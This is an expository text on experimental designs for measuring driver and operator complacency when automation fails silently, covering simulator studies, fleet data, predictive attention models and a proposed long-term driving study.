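Most researchers inject failures in simulators for safety. De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would allow the usual takeover experiment in a real car without extreme precautions, such as inflatable obstacles.

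### One failure at the end

In a *single-failure design*, each participant encounters only one failure, often near the end of the session. Molloy and Parasuraman's half-hour flight task is an example. A researcher can use this design to estimate what share of people miss their first failure after a known time without one, but not how often any one person would miss failures. Even a long session covers only hours of use, rather than months.

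Repeated sessions lengthen the period without failures. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues had 45 people drive a 25-minute simulated city commute five times over 9 to 13 days. About 19 minutes into the last drive, the partial automation did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign or to a construction barrier about 50 metres beyond it, and it gave no warning. In every drive, 23 of the drivers received five takeover requests, each with four seconds' notice. The other 22 had seen the automation handle every situation before the failure.

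Each person spent about four and a quarter hours in the laboratory to provide one response. Of the 22 drivers who had received no takeover requests, eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, including two who crashed. Of the other 23, four came that close, including one who crashed. The difference in close calls was not significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.19), but the drivers without takeover requests reacted significantly later (p = 0.039). A reaction time contains more information than a pass or a fail, which matters when each person meets only one failure. Nkusi and colleagues recorded the longest possible reaction time, 5.79 seconds, for drivers who never reacted, instead of leaving them out.

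However, the researchers tested the two groups about six months apart instead of assigning people at random, and the group without takeover requests reported more trust before anyone had driven. Part of the difference between the groups at the failure may therefore come from differences between the participants themselves.

The last session is also a poor time for a surprise failure. Among drivers without takeover requests, glances away from the road seemed to get longer up to the fourth drive, then shorter in the fifth, even before the failure. Nkusi and colleagues suspect that people knew the fifth drive was their last and expected something unusual. Researchers could avoid this by booking more sessions than they plan to run, much as Reichenbach and colleagues concealed when their experiment would end.

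*A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2019) introduced an unexpected emergency on the fourth of five days. Its 49 drivers used conditional automation on a simulated commute and normally had 60 seconds to prepare before taking over. On the fourth day, bad weather led to an emergency request to take over with only ten seconds' notice. Average trust did not fall, and drivers stayed closer to the centre of the lane after this takeover than on any other day. But every driver had the emergency on the same day, so the better lane-keeping could have come from the urgent alarm or from three days of practice. A second group that had the emergency on the first day would have helped to separate these explanations.

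### Groups that see no failure

Researchers can also include a control group whose automation never fails, to measure how trust and attention change through practice, boredom or fatigue alone. In *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) gave all the drivers in their first experiment a takeover request but only some of them a malfunction, and measured trust repeatedly during the drive. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) compared one failure with none in three experiments, on loan decisions, X-ray images and industrial process control.

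With this design, a researcher can estimate how much a failure changes trust or checking, but not how well the control group would have responded to one. She can also see how often people in the control group intervene when nothing is wrong. If 10 percent of them brake where the car fails for the other group, some of that group's apparent detections are probably ordinary caution.

It also helps to *preregister* the experiment by recording the main measure and the planned analysis before collecting data. Researchers can score a driver's response to a single failure by whether the driver braked, how soon, how hard, how close the car came to the obstacle, or where the driver was looking. Testing five unrelated measures at the 5 percent level would give a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent, chance of at least one significant result even if there were no real effect. Measures of the same event are correlated,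 so the actual chance would be lower, though still above 5 percent.

### Records of real driving

Owners of automated cars drive many hours that researchers don't have to pay for. If a failure occurs once every 1,000 hours, 1,000 owners who each use the automation for an hour every working day will have about one failure a day between them, or about 50 in ten weeks. From recordings of these trips, a researcher could estimate how often real failures happen and see how people respond to them after months or years of use.

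De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of pooled fleet data covering 159,840 disengagements in California, but it concerns trained safety drivers. MIT has a large collection of recordings of ordinary drivers, but Nkusi and colleagues know of no published study that has used it mainly to examine how people change with repeated use of partial automation.

The main difficulty is finding the failures in the recordings. Crashes are easy to find, but a failure that a driver catches by braking early may look like any other takeover. Suppose that drivers catch 70 out of 100 dangerous failures and crash in the other 30, and that a search finds all 30 crashes but only 35 of the catches. The measured miss rate is then 30 out of 65, or 46 percent, instead of 30 percent.

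Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) planned to use accident reports in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, a review of how pilots notice unexpected events. They dropped the reports because the pilots had almost always noticed the problem eventually, and flight recorder data without video or eye tracking rarely showed when.

Even with perfect recordings, a researcher could not be sure that long use had caused a difference between new and experienced drivers, because people choose how much to use the automation, and those who distrust it may stop using it.

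### Predicting responses from routine behaviour

Some researchers use computer models to predict how people will respond to failures that are too rare to observe. *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* (Sebok and Wickens, 2017) describes three such tools, for cockpit automation, a robotic arm and a life-support system. All three draw on a model of how people notice unexpected visual events.

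In this model, a simulated eye moves about twice a second around the operator's displays and the view outside. It tends to go to places that stand out, are close to where it is already looking, change often, or matter for the task. Researchers can adjust these factors until the eye divides its time as real operators do in routine work. They then add an unexpected event and run the simulation 1,000 times. If the eye doesn't reach the event within 7.5 seconds, the run counts as a miss.

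Wickens and colleagues compared the model's predictions with pooled results from 25 cockpit simulator studies. Across six conditions, the predicted miss rates were within 14 percentage points of the real ones, and the correlation between them was 0.73. But the model underestimated the effect of a first surprise. Pilots missed 50 percent of events outside the window when the event was the first unexpected one in the experiment, and 23 percent when it was a later one. The model predicted a gap of about ten points.

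One explanation Wickens and colleagues offer is that a first failure differs in kind from later ones, not just in how unexpected it is. Another is that more of the pilots facing a first surprise had a display that drew their eyes down into the cockpit. Pilots missed 41 percent of surprise events inside the cockpit, whether the surprise was their first or a later one, so the first-failure effect may depend on where people have to look.

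Sebok and Wickens report much higher correlations, 0.97 for the robotic arm and 0.99 for the time to detect a life-support fault, but these come from only three and four conditions respectively. If predictions and results were unrelated, correlations at least this strong, positive or negative, would still occur about 16 percent of the time with three conditions and 1 percent of the time with four. A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted times are right, because a model whose predictions were all half the observed times would still have a correlation of 1.

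A designer can use such a model to find out with little effort which of several displays is likely to hide a failure. She can't use it to find out how months of use change people, because she has to enter how strongly the operator expects a failure, and nobody knows the right value for a driver after six months. Someone also has to check the predictions against real failures. For the life-support tool, Sebok and Wickens describe an experiment in which an aid helped people diagnose faults, then unexpectedly gave no advice at the end.

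A model's predictions also depend on the kind of experiment behind it. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* measured steering in many silent failures of varying severity, then simulated hypothetical failures on the road. Because the experiment included so many failures, its results apply best to drivers who already expect one. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) instead used an experiment of about an hour in which the automation never failed. Such data can help predict routine reliance, but they can't test predictions about how people respond to a failure.

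### Comparing one week with twelve

To test whether complacency builds up over time, a researcher needs two groups that encounter the same failure after different amounts of failure-free use. The groups' experience should otherwise be as similar as possible.

A study could randomly assign participants to two groups and have both drive a 30-minute simulated commute three times a week for 12 weeks. In the long-use group, partial automation drives for the last 20 minutes of every trip. The short-use group drives manually for 11 weeks and uses the automation only in the twelfth. By the end, both groups know the route, the simulator and the cameras equally well.

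In the 36th drive, 15 minutes after the automation comes on, it fails to brake for a stationary lorry and gives no warning. By then, the short-use group has had 55 minutes of failure-free automated driving, and the long-use group has had 715 minutes, or almost 12 hours. The researcher has booked everyone for 14 weeks so that nobody expects a surprise in week 12. An ethics committee would have to approve this deception, and she would explain it to participants afterwards.

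The failure should happen at the same place on the route for every driver. If the researcher triggered it whenever a driver looked away, she would hide any difference between the groups in how often drivers look away.

She would need several measures:

- The main one is whether the driver brakes or steers before a set deadline. Pilot tests should place the deadline so that about half of new users meet it. Crashes would be too rare, since only three of Nkusi and colleagues' 45 drivers crashed, and telling a crash rate of 10 percent from one of 20 would take 199 people per group.
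- Eye tracking shows whether people check the road less over the weeks. The researcher should record the length of each glance as well as the total, because Nkusi and colleagues' drivers looked away about 20 percent of the time in every session even as single glances seemed to lengthen. The guide *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats more frequent looking at an automated task as a sign of less trust, but here it is better to measure trust separately.
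- Participants rate their trust once a week, before a drive, so that the question doesn't remind them to watch the automation while driving. They rate it again immediately after the failure. In *How Can I Trust You?*, trust had already begun to recover ten seconds after a second failure ended.
- After the failure, everyone drives manually and has to brake for a lorry that pulls out. If the long-use group is slower here too, lack of manual practice may explain a poor response to the failure.

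Dropout would be a serious problem. Large and colleagues lost three of 52 people to simulator sickness, and Nkusi and colleagues excluded ten of 55 for missed sessions, technical problems or nausea. Together that is 12 percent over five sessions. At the same rate per session, the study would lose 61 percent of its participants by the 36th session. That estimate is probably too high, because people who feel sick in a simulator or dislike the task are likely to leave early. If the researcher plans for 40 percent dropout, she has to recruit 310 people to finish with 186.

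If each visit lasts 45 minutes and participants who drop out leave halfway through the experiment on average, the experiment would take about 6,700 participant-hours. That would take more than three years on a single simulator running 40 hours a week, so several laboratories would probably have to share the work.

Dropout could also create a false result. If careful people left the study more often than careless ones, the long-use group would detect fewer failures even if nobody had become more complacent. Similarly, distraction in the first Volvo trial may have risen partly because cautious drivers stopped using Pilot Assist. To check for this, the researcher should compare the early glances of people who left with those of people who stayed.

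The main comparison is the share of each group that detects the failure, but its meaning depends on the other measures.

| Long-use group compared with short-use group | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Detects fewer failures, and its glances away have lengthened | Supports a build-up of complacency |
| Detects fewer failures, but its glances have not changed | People may look without expecting trouble, or may have lost manual skill |
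| Detects as many failures, but its glances have lengthened | People check less, but not enough to affect this failure |
| Does not differ in detection or glances | Contradicts a large build-up after the first hour |
| Detects more failures | Contradicts a harmful build-up, and suggests that experience helps |

If 40 percent of each group of 93 detected the failure, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from −14 to +14 percentage points. The researcher could rule out a 20-point drop but not a 10-point drop. Complacency that develops within the first hour would also affect both groups equally. She could check for this by comparing the short-use group's glances in its first and last automated drives.

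A study with only two groups can't show whether complacency levels off or keeps growing. A third group with four weeks of use would help, although even the long-use group has done less automated driving than many commuters do in a month.

### What papers should report

De Winter and colleagues ask researchers to justify their design choices, or to explain that they are studying a "what if" scenario that would be extremely rare in reality. Five pieces of information would help readers to judge how far an experiment is from ordinary use:

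- **Failures per hour of automated driving**, with a separate rate for each kind. Nkusi and colleagues' second group met 12 takeover requests an hour but only about 0.5 silent failures.
- **Minutes of use before the first failure**, including practice and earlier sessions. For the silent failure in the same experiment, this was about two hours, although a reader who counted only the final drive would put it at 19 minutes.
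- **First-failure results on their own**, including the number of people who never responded. Even if one experiment has too few participants for a firm conclusion, other researchers can combine its results with those of similar experiments.
- **Trust before any failure**, for each group. Without the ratings from before the first drive, readers of Nkusi and colleagues' paper might have attributed the whole difference in trust to the takeover requests.
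- **What participants were told about reliability**, in the exact words. Large and colleagues told drivers that the car could control "all aspects of the driving task" but might need them to take over with appropriate notice. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), where every automated trial contained a silent failure, participants learned beforehand that the system might falsely detect objects and cause collisions. Such wording can affect responses without affecting trust. Chouchane and colleagues (2026), in *Trust rises, attention falls*, gave 55 drivers different briefings before a 15-minute drive with partial automation. Trust rose similarly in every group, but drivers who had learned about the system's capabilities took over faster than those who had learned about its limits.
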